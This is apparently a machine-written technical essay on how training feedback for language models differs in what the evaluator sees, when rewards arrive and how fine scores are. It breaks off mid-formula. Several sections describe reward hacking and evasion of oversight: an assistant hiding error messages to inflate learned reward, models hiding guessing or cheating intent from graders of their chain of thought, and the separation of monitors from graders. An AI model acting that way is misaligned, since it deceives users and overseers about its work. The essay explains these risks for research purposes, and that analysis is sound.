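# Evaluator information, reward timing and scoring resolution: three separate properties of training feedback

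## How feedback reaches a model, and what "granularity" is used to mean

Training feedback is information about the quality of an AI system's outputs that a learning algorithm can use to change the system. For a language model, it is often a numerical score that a person, a program or another model gives after looking at some of what the language model wrote. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Scores can differ in how much of the work they are based on, how often they are given, and how many values they can take, from pass or fail to a mark out of a hundred. These properties are separate, but researchers who describe feedback as fine-grained or coarse, dense or sparse, and process-based or outcome-based often treat these pairs of terms as different names for one contrast.

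A small arithmetic problem shows where the words come apart. Twelve pens cost $2 each, with 25% off. What is the total? A language model writes:

1. 12 × 2 = 24.
2. 25% of 24 is 8.
3. 24 − 8 = 18.
4. The answer is 18.

The answer is right and the working is wrong. A quarter of 24 is 6, and 24 − 8 is 16, and the two mistakes happen to cancel. A program that compares the last line with an answer key gives the solution a 1. A reader who goes through it and marks, at each line, whether the steps so far are correct gives 1, 0, 0, 0. (The last 0 may look harsh, since 18 is the right number. But the reader is judging everything up to that point, and by line 4 that includes two false lines.)

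### The basic vocabulary

The usual setting is reinforcement learning, in which a system repeatedly attempts a task, receives rewards and shifts towards whatever was rewarded more. The model in training is called the *policy*, a rule that chooses the next output based on what has happened so far. A *trajectory* is everything that happens in one attempt, from the prompt to the end, including effects on the environment. In the pens example, the trajectory is four lines of text. For an agent that searches the web, it also includes the search results.

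A *step* is one segment of a trajectory, and researchers choose how to divide the trajectory into steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treats each line of a solution as a step. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) starts from a formal account in which each time step is a single token (a word or piece of a word), and lets a reasoning step span several tokens. An *episode* is one complete attempt, after which the task restarts.

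The *evaluator* is the person, program or model that scores the work, and a *reward* is a score that the learning algorithm uses. People are too slow to score the many attempts that training requires, so developers often train a *reward model*, a second model that learns from labelled solutions to predict the label of a new one. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from labels that mark whether the whole solution succeeded, while a process reward model (PRM) learns from labels on individual steps.

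*Credit assignment* is the learning algorithm's division of reward among the earlier choices that may have earned it. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from its crudest form. Policy-gradient algorithms, a large family, try to maximise the average reward J(θ) = E[R(τ)], where τ is a trajectory, R(τ) is its reward and θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy. The direction in which to adjust them is

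∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to its choice aₜ in situation sₜ. R(τ) sits outside the sum, so it multiplies the term for every choice alike. If the pen solution earns a 1 from the answer check, the update gives "25% of 24 is 8" exactly the same weight as "12 × 2 = 24".

### Where "process-based" and "outcome-based" come from

In this literature the two labels go back to a 2022 post by Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. They said almost none of the ideas were new and gave most of the credit to Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato. They place machine-learning systems on a spectrum from process to outcome. At the process end, developers split a task into parts that people can understand and train the system with "direct supervision of reasoning steps". At the outcome end, developers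 optimise the whole system at once, with "supervision of final results".

Both phrases refer to what is supervised, and neither refers to the number of labels. Half of the definition is instead about whether the parts of the system have jobs that make sense on their own. In one of the post's examples, an adviser for business decisions, the contrast is between hindsight and foresight. The outcome-based version learns from business returns, while the process-based version imitates actions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand. Ought places another example, the question-answering system WebGPT, in the middle of the spectrum because it learns its search queries from ratings of the final answers instead of by imitating human queries.

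Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, tested this contrast on grade-school word problems much like the one about the pens. They describe outcome-based approaches as those that "supervise the final result" and process-based approaches as those that "supervise each step of the reasoning process". The word "each" implies a label for every step, so this definition refers to both what the evaluator sees and how many labels there are.

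Their own methods do not fit it neatly, though. They class ordinary fine-tuning on human-written solutions as process-based, even though the model only learns to imitate text and no evaluator scores its attempts. Their ORM fits even less well. Following a 2021 paper by Cobbe and colleagues, they train it to predict a label after every step, and each label records whether the final answer was right. So for the pen solution, the ORM learns from 1, 1, 1, 1 and the PRM from 1, 0, 0, 0. Both get four labels, so the number of labels does not distinguish the "outcome" model from the "process" one.

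The PRM's human labels are also easy to misread, because all the step labels for a solution came from a single judgement. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A step counted as a major mistake if it expressed something incorrect or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right solution. The researchers then labelled every step before the mistake "correct" and every step from the mistake onward "incorrect". In the pens example, an annotator would mark only line 2, and the researchers would derive the labels 1, 0, 0, 0 from that. They turned judgements on 1,560 solutions into 9,856 step labels this way.

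*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, extends the comparison to harder mathematics. It defines outcome supervision as feedback "for a final result" and process supervision as feedback "for each intermediate reasoning step". These definitions again combine what the evaluator sees with the number of scores. The labelling differs from DeepMind's, however. Annotators could call a step positive, negative or neutral, with neutral reserved for ambiguous cases such as a valid but unhelpful move, and the researchers deliberately used no labels after the first incorrect step. In the pens example, the first step would get a positive label, the second a negative one, and later steps none.

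They had a reason for stopping there. With a correct solution, both kinds of supervision carry the same information, that every step is fine. With an incorrect one, both reveal that a mistake exists, and process supervision adds where it is. Labels beyond the first mistake would have widened that advantage and muddied the comparison. (The argument assumes an outcome label that tracks the working. A check of the final answer calls the pen solution correct, a kind of misgrading that Lightman and colleagues acknowledge.)

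### Supervision happens in two places

A developer who uses a reward model supervises in two stages, first using labels to train the reward model and then using the reward model's scores to train the policy. One stage can be "process-based" when the other is not.

Lightman and colleagues state explicitly that they mean "the supervision given to the reward model". They did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions. They tested each reward model by having it pick the best of many finished solutions to a problem and checking how often the pick had the right answer. To rank the solutions, they gave each one a single score, the product of the PRM's probabilities that the individual steps were correct. If a developer used that product as the reward for a policy, the reward model would have learned from step labels, but the policy would receive one score per attempt.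 Calling this arrangement "process-based" would describe how the reward model was trained but mislead readers about the feedback the policy receives.

Uesato and colleagues did train policies, by a method called expert iteration. The policy writes many candidates, a selection rule keeps the good ones, and the researchers fine-tune the policy on what remains. They compared three selection rules:

- *Final-answer RL* uses no reward model. It samples complete solutions and discards those with a wrong answer. The flawed pen solution would survive.
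- *ORM-RL* samples 96 complete solutions and keeps the one that the ORM scores highest.
- *PRM-RL* samples 96 candidates for the next line only, keeps the one with the highest PRM score and continues from there, until an answer appears or the solution reaches 15 steps. With a good PRM, "25% of 24 is 8" would lose to any candidate that said 6.

The usual terms describe ORM-RL worst. Its reward model is trained on labels that depend only on final answers, but it receives the full text when it scores, and the experiment showed that a model of this kind can learn to detect bad working. In PRM-RL, Uesato and colleagues treat each line as a separate episode, so an "episode" in their description of this method is much shorter than a complete attempt at the problem.

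### What "granularity" and "density" refer to

By 2026 the meaning of "granularity" had broadened further. Pan and colleagues first use it for where rewards attach: the end of the response, the end of each step, or every token. They later write that the granularity of reward signals "can be sparse (outcome-based) or dense (process-based)", which uses one word for both the number of rewards and the process/outcome distinction. By that usage, a PRM whose step scores are multiplied into one number would be both sparse and dense.

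*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) covers training against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. Shan and Shao apply "granularity" to tokens, reasoning steps, whole responses and checklist items. Checklist items don't belong with the others, as Shan and Shao notice. With a checklist, they write, "the granularity lies in the criterion decomposition", and the text being judged may still be the whole response. Suppose a grader asks whether the pen solution multiplies correctly, takes off the right discount and arrives at 18. Those are three questions about one text, and if the grader adds up the answers, the policy gets one reward. Shan and Shao nonetheless credit such fine-grained criteria with "denser feedback". Elsewhere they call binary checklists "easy to aggregate but coarse", because each answer is only a yes or no. The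 same checklist can therefore count as both fine-grained and coarse in one survey, and both descriptions are defensible.

*GEAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents, also uses "granularity" for the fineness of the score. It says that automatic checks such as compilers provide "robust binary feedback" but have a "coarse granularity" that makes credit assignment over long tasks harder, and it contrasts them with the "nuanced, continuous signals" of reward models. Binary and continuous scores differ in how many values they can take. The difficulty with long tasks seems to come mostly from having one score for the entire trajectory. Even a continuous score, such as 0.73 at the end of a hundred actions, would not show which action was bad.

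The "granularity" in GEAR's full name is different again and refers to the size of the stretches of text over which the method adjusts credit. GEAR keeps the evaluator's single outcome reward but changes how the algorithm spreads it. It compares the probability the model gave each token with the probability the same model gives that token after seeing the correct solution. Where the two differ sharply, it marks off a stretch of text and gives that stretch less credit in a successful attempt and more blame in a failed one.

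The term "density" is also ambiguous. Shen and colleagues define reward density as "the number of positions in the response that receive a training signal", and they discuss credit assignment under a separate heading, but two of the methods in their table, GRPO-VPS and SPO, appear under both headings. The overlap may come from the phrase "training signal", because an algorithm that copies one final score to every token has, read literally, given every token a training signal. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, use "reward density" even more loosely. They survey models that generate by refining a noisy or masked draft over many rounds, and their density axis includes a single reward at the end, a "double-polar" scheme that sets preferred final outputs against dispreferred ones, a weighted mean of step rewards, and separate rewards at every step.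 The double-polar scheme adds a negative side to the single final reward but doesn't reward any other point in the trajectory.

Three properties account for most of this confusion. *Evaluator information* is the part of the trajectory, and any outside material, that the evaluator sees before scoring. *Reward timing* is the set of points in the trajectory (tokens, steps or the end of the episode) that receive separate rewards. *Scoring resolution* is the number of different values that a single score can take. Credit assignment is separate from all three, because the learning algorithm does it with whatever rewards it receives. The *criterion* is also separate. It is the question that the evaluator answers with a score, such as "is this step correct?" or "will this lead to the right answer?"

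In the pens example, the answer check and the reader have the same scoring resolution because both give only scores of 0 or 1. They differ in evaluator information because the check uses only the 18 and an answer key, while the reader sees all four lines. If each of the reader's labels becomes a reward, they also differ in reward timing, since the reader gives four rewards and the check gives one. They also score different things. So if a policy trained on the reader's labels made fewer mistakes than one trained on the answer check, we couldn't tell from that result alone whether the improvement came from the reader seeing all four lines, the three extra rewards, or the change in what was scored.

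## What the evaluator observes

Neither the answer check nor the reader in the pens example receives the model's *private reasoning*, which is text that a model writes before or between its visible outputs (often called its chain of thought). A developer may or may not pass this text on to the evaluator. Without it, each evaluator's scores can reflect only the rest of the attempt.

We can write this as a function. Let O take a trajectory τ and return O(τ), which is what the evaluator observes of it. The evaluator may also have outside material m, such as an answer key, which comes with the task and stays the same whatever the policy does. The feedback on the attempt is then

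feedback = f(O(τ), m)

where f stands for the evaluator's judgement. It includes the criterion, the scoring resolution and the reward timing, so it may return one number or a long list of them. Anything the evaluator knows about this particular attempt has to come through O.

O covers what the evaluator takes in, which can be much less than what is supplied. A person with ten minutes to review a log of ten thousand lines observes only the lines they read. O also covers facts that affect the score without anyone looking at them. If a program deducts a tenth of a point for every step, it uses the number of steps, so that number belongs in O even if nobody reads the steps.

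### Final state, transcript and private reasoning

Three choices of O are common. The evaluator can get the *final state* (the answer given or the condition of the environment when the episode ends), the *transcript* (the record of visible outputs, actions and tool results), or the transcript together with the private reasoning.

In a maths problem, each of these contains the one before. The final answer is the last line of the solution, and the solution is part of everything the model wrote. More exactly, one observation is at least as informative as another if anyone who has the first can always work out the second. For example, anyone who has the four lines about the pens can work out that the answer given was 18. It is therefore natural to think of evaluator information as a ladder, with the final state on the bottom rung.

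Agents break the ladder. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026), a guide to testing agents, separates the transcript of an attempt from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may finish by telling the customer that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. (Anthropic counts reasoning as part of the transcript, whereas here it stays separate.) Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the same booking, chooses the same flight each time and ends with the same message to the customer:

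| Attempt | Visible record | Private reasoning | Reservation exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Confirms the dates, then books | Compares the fares | Yes |
| B | Same as A | Same as A | No, the airline's system failed to save it |
| C | Books without confirming the dates | Compares the fares | Yes |
| D | Same as A | Picks a flight at random | Yes |

An evaluator that only queries the database can identify B but can't tell A, C and D apart. An evaluator that only has the transcript can identify C, but not B or D. If it also has the private reasoning, it can identify D as well, but it still can't tell A from B, which is the difference the customer cares about most. An evaluator needs the transcript, the reasoning and the database to tell all four apart.

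The transcript can contain evidence about the final state. If the agent had looked up the reservation after booking, attempt B's transcript would have ended with a failed search. But the evaluator would then depend on the agent to run the search.

People who build tests for agents already have to decide what the grader should observe. Anthropic gives the example of WebArena, a set of browser tasks whose graders check the underlying system to confirm that an order went through, rather than relying on a confirmation page. Anthropic's sample grading plan for a customer-support agent combines several observations. One grader checks that the system has processed the refund, and another checks that the agent called the tool for verifying the customer's identity, since either can happen without the other.

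### Identical observations get identical feedback

The definition of O leads to a simple argument about what better timing or finer scores can't do. It has three premises:

1. The feedback on an attempt depends on that attempt only through O(τ).
2. Two trajectories for the same task, τ and τ′, look the same to the evaluator, so O(τ) = O(τ′).
3. Reward timing and scoring resolution belong to f. Changing them changes what the evaluator does with an observation, but leaves the observation as it was.

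Therefore, τ and τ′ get the same feedback, regardless of its timing or resolution. Ranking one above the other requires changing O.

Real evaluators are noisier than the first premise implies, because two people can disagree about the same thing. Uesato and colleagues had two raters check solutions that reached the right answer. For their best model, the raters found a mistake in the working of 3.4% of these solutions on average. That figure falls to 0.0% if both raters have to find a mistake and rises to 6.8% if one is enough. With noisy evaluators, the conclusion is that τ and τ′ have the same chance of getting any given score. One may still score higher than the other on a single attempt, but only by luck, which averages out over many attempts.

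A developer who adds a reward halfway through an episode often adds an observation too, for example by querying the database at that point. If the new feedback separates two trajectories that used to look the same, it does so because of the query. Adding the reward without the query would not have separated them.

Now apply this to the pens. Alongside the flawed solution, imagine a sound one:

1. 12 × 2 = 24.
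2. 25% of 24 is 6.
3. 24 − 6 = 18.
4. The answer is 18.

The answer check observes only the final answer, which is 18 in both solutions, so it gives both a 1. If the developer has the check mark out of a hundred instead, both solutions get 100. If the developer also attaches a reward to each of the four lines, both get 100, 100, 100, 100. The scale is finer and there are four times as many rewards, but they still don't favor the solution that takes a quarter of 24 to be 6 over the one that takes it to be 8. An evaluator that reads the lines could distinguish the two solutions by giving each a single pass or fail.

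An evaluator who reads only the visible solution can't always tell how the model reached it. Two attempts could both end in the sound solution above, word for word. In one, the model's private reasoning multiplies, takes off the discount and gets 18. In the other, it guesses 18 at the start and then looks for lines that would lead there. The evaluator gives both attempts 1, 1, 1, 1, which is right if the criterion is whether each line is correct. But if the developer wants a model that calculates, this feedback strengthens guessing as much as calculation. Smaller steps or finer marks wouldn't help, because the difference is in text the evaluator doesn't see.

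This argument covers only pairs of attempts that look the same. An answer check can still favour sound working on average. Suppose careful arithmetic reaches the right answer on nine problems out of ten, and careless arithmetic on only one, because its mistakes usually don't cancel. Over many problems, the careful habit earns nine times as much reward, even though only the answers are checked. Averaging stops helping when the bad habit reliably produces the same observation as the good one. A model that can fake the evidence of success on every problem gets the same reward as one that succeeds, however many problems are included.

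A richer observation does not guarantee better feedback. It lets the evaluator tell two attempts apart, but the evaluator still has to notice the difference, and the criterion has to take it into account. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which the model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the rules it had to follow and reached a better result for the user. The test as written counted this as a failure because its criterion did not credit the better result.

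### Answer keys and reference solutions

An answer check that received the answer 18 but had no answer key couldn't score it. An evaluator's information therefore includes outside material, such as the key. The two best-known sets of human step labels differ in how much outside material the labelers received.

Uesato and colleagues' annotators had a reference solution, but Lightman and colleagues gave their labelers only the correct final answer when building PRM800K, a public dataset of about 800,000 step labels. They withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing the labelers towards one solution path, and supplied the final answer because it sometimes helps people resolve their own misunderstandings.

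A reference solution to the pen problem would contain the line "25% of 24 is 6", so an annotator comparing it with the flawed solution would probably spot the mistake straight away. The correct final answer, 18, is less useful and could even mislead, because the flawed solution also ends in 18 and an annotator in a hurry might take the match as a sign that the working is fine.

In the main phase of labelling PRM800K, only 13.2% of the solutions ended with the correct answer, because Lightman and colleagues chose solutions that looked convincing but had a wrong answer. The answer key helps a good deal with such solutions, since a labeler who can see that the answer is wrong knows that at least one step must be wrong before finding it. A labeler could learn this and more from a reference solution, but it could also make a valid alternative route look like an error. Comparing the two datasets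 can't show which arrangement produces better labels, because the datasets also differ in their problems, models and labelling rules.

When developers train a reward model on such labels, the labelers and the reward model each have their own O. Uesato and colleagues' PRM has to score a new solution from only the problem and the steps so far, so it learns to predict the judgement of labelers who also had a reference solution.

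This can work well, because errors often leave traces that a reward model can learn to recognise. But the argument from identical observations also applies to the reward model. Suppose labelers read the private reasoning and reject every solution the model reached by guessing the answer and working backwards, while the reward model sees only the visible text. If 30% of the solutions with the same visible text were guessed, the reward model has to give them all the same score, and the most accurate score is a 0.7 chance of approval. The labelers' extra knowledge lowers the score for that text, but the reward model still can't distinguish the guessed solutions from the calculated ones.

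### What happens when people can't see everything

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what partial observation does to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the form they study, a person compares pairs of attempts, the developer infers a reward function from the choices, and a policy trains to maximise it. Earlier theory assumed that the person sees everything. The chance that they prefer attempt s to attempt s′ is then

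P(s preferred to s′) = σ(β(G(s) − G(s′)))

where G is the *return*, the total reward that an attempt deserves. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better attempt. Under this assumption, enough comparisons reveal G up to an added constant, and that is all anyone needs to find the best policy.

Lang and colleagues change one thing. The person sees only O(s), forms a belief about what might have happened, and compares the returns they expect under that belief. Write B(s′ | O(s)) for the probability that the person gives to s′ after seeing O(s). If the developer runs ordinary RLHF and ignores the gap, then (in the case where each course of events produces one definite observation) the return it learns is

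G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

with the sum running over every s′ that might have happened. G_obs is how good an attempt looks. It depends on s only through O(s), so two attempts that look the same have the same G_obs, as in the argument above. Lang and colleagues prove that a policy which maximises the average of G_obs is optimal by the lights of RLHF, even with unlimited comparisons. More data of the same kind therefore doesn't help.

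Their example is an assistant that installs software and can redirect error messages so that the user never sees them. Some invented numbers show how this goes wrong. Let a successful installation be worth 10 and a failure with a visible error −5. A failure with a hidden error is worth −6, since the user also loses the clue to what went wrong. When the log is quiet, the user thinks there is an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of a hidden failure. A quiet log therefore looks worth

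0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−6) = 6.8.

When the assistant hides the error, the learned reward of a failed installation rises from −5 to 6.8, while the true value drops from −5 to −6. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the policy appears to do better than it does. They measure it by the overestimation error, the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, which is 12.8 here.

The same user underrates a real success after a quiet log, which looks worth 6.8 when the success is worth 10. Suppose the assistant can print a long log that proves the installation worked, but the log takes up user time worth 1. The true value falls from 10 to 9. But the user no longer has any doubt, so the learned reward rises from 6.8 to 9, and training favours the long log. Lang and colleagues use the term *overjustification* for a policy that gives up true reward to make a good impression.

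The paper's main theorem applies when each course of events produces one definite observation. In that case, if the policy that RLHF favours is worse than the truly best one, it shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. In the invented example it shows both, because it hides errors after failures and prints needless proof after successes.

The result depends on how the user forms beliefs. If the user knew exactly how the assistant behaved and reasoned perfectly about it, they would discount quiet logs by the correct amount, and the learned reward would be right on average. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and training makes it harder to reach because the policy keeps changing. They also expect real people to choose no better than the idealized user in their model, so the analysis is optimistic in that respect.

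The paper also considers what a developer could do with knowledge of the user's beliefs. Sometimes the developer can recover the true value of an outcome the user never saw. Suppose the developer knows that the user takes a quiet log to mean an 80% chance of a real success and a 20% chance of a hidden failure, and other comparisons have already fixed the value of a real success at 10. If the user values a quiet log at 6.8, then the value x of a hidden failure must satisfy 0.8 × 10 + 0.2x = 6.8, so x = −6.

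The argument from identical observations still applies here, because the user gives the same feedback to a success and a hidden failure when neither log shows a problem.

The difference comes from the developer's later calculation. To use that −6 in training, the reward function also has to run on a record that separates hidden failures from successes, so the missing information has to come from that record. The calculation often has no unique solution. Lang and colleagues show that the feedback can be ambiguous enough to permit arbitrarily bad policies, though in some settings the ambiguity vanishes. In small proof-of-concept experiments, modelling the person's limited view improved the results.

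Lang and colleagues let observations depend on the state of the environment, but they leave out cases where an AI system directly tells people how its actions turned out. Their example is a system that manages someone's assets and assures them of gains that don't exist. The flight-booking agent also reports its own results, so the theory doesn't fully cover it. Allowing such reports seems unlikely to make the problem smaller.

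### When more information makes feedback worse

An ideal evaluator scoring a fixed set of attempts should get all the available information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. But real evaluators can't always ignore what they read, and in training the attempts change as the policy adapts to whatever earns reward.

Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions as a precaution against the first problem, not because they had measured its effect. The same problem could arise with agents. A grader that only queries the database will fail attempt B, but one that also reads a confident, well-organised transcript might pass it. To find out how a particular judge behaves, a researcher could hold the judge, the criterion and the attempts fixed, vary only what the judge receives, and compare its scores with the findings of a thorough investigation. This would not show how the policy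 changes once the judge's scores become rewards.

That change matters most for private reasoning. Suppose a grader reads the reasoning behind a pen solution, finds that the model guessed 18 and worked backwards, and marks the solution down. Even a single score at the end then puts training pressure on the reasoning, because what the model writes there affects its reward. The model can raise its score either by calculating or by guessing as before and leaving the guess out of the text. If the written reasoning looks the same in both cases, the grader has to treat them alike. Private reasoning is also text the model writes, and it may not be a complete account of how the model got its answer.

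There is some evidence for this. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI researchers who found that training the chain of thought directly, for instance to contain no thoughts of cheating, may improve performance in the short run. But it didn't remove all the misbehaviour, and it could lead a model to hide its intent. The researchers recommended against putting strong pressure of this kind on frontier models' reasoning.

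A developer can show a monitor all of a model's work and a grader less of it, to keep the model's reasoning useful for monitoring. The monitor reads the work to alert people to trouble, while the grader's scores train the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model is easier to monitor if it states its intention to cheat in its chain of thought than if it leaves this out.

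OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, sets out initial practices, which the company expects to revise, for documenting the safety of reinforcement learning runs. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one of them is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. Training may still put some pressure on the hidden reasoning, because rewards for visible work change the same model that writes the reasoning.

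A grader that doesn't see the reasoning can't tell the guessed pen solution from the calculated one. Withholding the reasoning therefore leaves the developer less able to correct the guessing but more likely to find out about it.

Keeping the reasoning away from graders also takes careful engineering. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several lapses at Anthropic. In the most recent, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed. For a large number of episodes, O therefore included text that the developer believed it had left out, although we can't tell from the amount of exposure how much the models' reasoning changed.

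## When reward is delivered

Reward timing describes which steps of a trajectory get their own reward. We can write the rewards for a trajectory with T steps as a list r₁, r₂, …, r_T, with a zero wherever there is no reward. When the answer check scores the flawed pen solution, the list is 0, 0, 0, 1. If we use each of the reader's labels as a reward instead, the list is 1, 0, 0, 0. The learning algorithm receives the same 0 for lines 2 to 4, which the reader judged to be wrong, as for lines 1 to 3 under the answer check, which never scored them.

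Counting the non-zero rewards can mislead about how often an attempt is judged. Developers who use RLHF often add a small penalty at every token for drifting away from the model that training started from, but the reward model still scores each attempt only once. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this penalty gives no information about how to raise the reward model's score.

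Reward timing here means a position in the trajectory, which can differ from when someone judges the work. In the first phase of PRM800K, which produced about 5% of the labels, Lightman and colleagues had labelers mark several candidates for the next step, and the solution then continued from a randomly chosen good one. In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions before labelers saw them, so most of the labels were assigned after the solution was finished.

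In the first phase, labels given during an attempt influenced what came next, which labels given afterwards can't do. Labelers could also write a step themselves if every candidate was bad. If a policy does better because somebody steers it midway, the improvement comes from the steering, and attaching the same labels to the same steps a day later wouldn't reproduce it.

Timing also differs from credit assignment, which the algorithm does after the rewards arrive. A common method weights each choice by its *return-to-go*, the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, because a choice can't affect earlier rewards. If the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 1, the return-to-go is 1 at every step. The algorithm uses the final reward four times, but that reward is still delivered only once, at the end.

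If every line of a correct solution receives a reward of 1, a four-line solution earns 4 and an eight-line solution earns 8. Maximising the total therefore favours longer solutions. The developer can remove this incentive by dividing each reward by the number of lines.

### Copying one judgement

Copying is safer when the copies are labels for training a reward model. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and trained on every token in a solution with the same final-answer label. Uesato and colleagues borrowed this method for their ORM. Lightman and colleagues used this method too, and scored each new solution using only the ORM's prediction at the last token.

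Cobbe and colleagues compared a model that makes a prediction at every token with one that makes a single prediction at the end of the solution. The token-level model learned more slowly at first but performed better in the end, while the single-prediction model soon showed signs of overfitting. They hypothesise that predicting throughout the solution pushes the model to judge the reasoning instead of memorising correct answers.

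Repeating a label adds no information about the solution it belongs to, but the model's predictions can still differ between tokens because many solutions share a beginning. Suppose 100 sampled solutions to the pen problem start with "12 × 2 = 24" and 60 of them reach 18. After that line, the targets are 60 ones and 40 zeros, so the best-fitting prediction is 0.6. If 30 of the 100 continue with "25% of 24 is 8" and only 3 of those reach 18, the best prediction after the second line is 0.1. The drop from 0.6 to 0.1 points to the mistake, even though no individual lines were labelled.

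*AutoPSV* (2024) builds on this and includes a proof that, for an optimally trained model of this kind, the score of a partial solution estimates the chance of eventually reaching a correct answer. The method locates the first error by applying a threshold to the change in score from step to step. The resulting labels can train a PRM.

The method is also less useful on hard problems, according to Lightman and colleagues. Most solutions to these problems contain an error somewhere, so labeling another one "wrong" adds little information, and the reward model has to infer where each one failed.

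Whether a copied label is accurate depends on the criterion. The labels 1, 1, 1, 1 are all correct for the flawed pen solution if they record whether the solution reaches 18. *FreePRM* (2025) uses copied labels provisionally to record whether each step is correct, and by that criterion three of these four are false. The method adds a "buffer" probability for steps whose status is uncertain, which absorbs some of the label noise.

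### Spreading one judgement

Chan and colleagues divide the score among the tokens instead. Their reward model is a transformer, the usual design for language models, which computes *attention weights* that set how much each token contributes to the next stage of the calculation. After the policy finishes a response, the reward model gives it a score r_C. The method averages the attention weights from the reward model's last layer across the layer's parallel units, then rescales them to sum to 1. Token t gets its weight α_t times r_C. A setting β between 0 and 1 controls how much of the score to spread this way, and the rest stays at the end of the response.

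Suppose the pen solution scores 1, its four lines have attention shares of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, and β is 0.5. The rewards are then 0.05, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.65, which still sum to 1. Chan and colleagues report faster and more stable training with this method. But attention only roughly indicates a line's merit. Line 2 has the largest share even though it is false, and because shares are never negative, no line of a successful solution can receive a negative reward.

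Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, spread the verdict of a language-model judge by estimating how much each token contributed to it. They work mainly on open-ended tasks, such as medical questions, where the judge checks a response against a rubric. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to a query.
2. The judge, a frozen copy of the policy from before training, reads the query, one whole response and one criterion, and outputs True or False.
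3. If the verdict z is True, the method computes how the log-probability of that verdict would respond to small changes in each token's *embedding* e_t, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. The result is a gradient g_t = ∇ log p(z), taken with respect to e_t.
4. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives a contribution b_t = g_t · e_t. To a first approximation, these contributions add up to the difference in log-probability between the real response and a blank one whose embeddings are all zero.
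5. A softmax turns the contributions into positive shares that sum to 1: α_t = exp(b_t/τ) / Σₖ exp(b_k/τ), where τ controls how evenly the reward spreads.
6. Each token gets its share of the criterion's weight. The method adds these up over all satisfied criteria and divides by the sum of the rubric's positive weights.
7. The algorithm computes each token's return-to-go and compares it with the returns of all the tokens in the group.

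The softmax in step 5 discards some of the information from step 4. If three tokens have contributions of 2, 0 and −1 and τ is 1, their shares are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The third token counted against the verdict but still receives a small share of the reward. And because the method spreads only the weights of satisfied criteria, when a response fails a criterion, the feedback doesn't indicate which part caused the failure.

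The judge reads the same material as it would for a single score, so its evaluator information is unchanged. But the developer extracts more from the judge, getting a number for every token instead of one True or False.

In the tests, this extra detail usually helped. A small model that scored 32.2 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, reached 39.5 after training with one reward per response and 44.5 after training with Grad2Reward. On HealthBench and a second medical dataset, Grad2Reward matched the single-reward method's performance in 1.7 to 1.9 times fewer training steps. On a set of science questions, however, RuscaRL, another method that uses one reward per response, scored 44.1 with the same small model, compared with 43.5 for Grad2Reward.

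Zhang and colleagues also tried two variants that base the shares on the size of each gradient and ignore its direction. They present these as clear improvements on the single-reward method, but the baseline scores in that comparison are identical to those of the untrained model in their main results. Against the trained baseline in the main results, both variants do worse on two of the four datasets, including HealthBench, where they score 38.7 and 38.0, compared with 39.5. So spreading a reward over tokens isn't reliably better than leaving it at the end, and the result depends on how good the shares are.

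Other papers now use Chan and colleagues' method as a baseline. *RED* (2024), for instance, compares it with another way to redistribute whole-response scores in question answering and summarisation.

### Learning token scores from outcome labels

A third approach builds the reward model so that its score for a whole response is already a sum of token scores. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, use two language models, one in training and one fixed as a reference, and define the score of a response y as

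r(y) = β log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to the response. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm splits into one term per token. Training needs only a label for the whole response. It raises r(y) for responses with right answers and lowers it for those with wrong ones, and afterwards the developer can read off the term for any token or add up the terms for a step.

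Suppose the reference model gives "6" a probability of 0.3 after "25% of 24 is", and training raises this to 0.6. The ratio is 2, and its natural logarithm is 0.69. Multiplying by Yuan and colleagues' β of 0.05 gives the token a reward of about 0.035. If the probability of "8" falls from 0.2 to 0.1, its reward is about −0.035.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total of these rewards has a meaning. After t steps it equals

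β log E[ exp( r(y)/β ) ]

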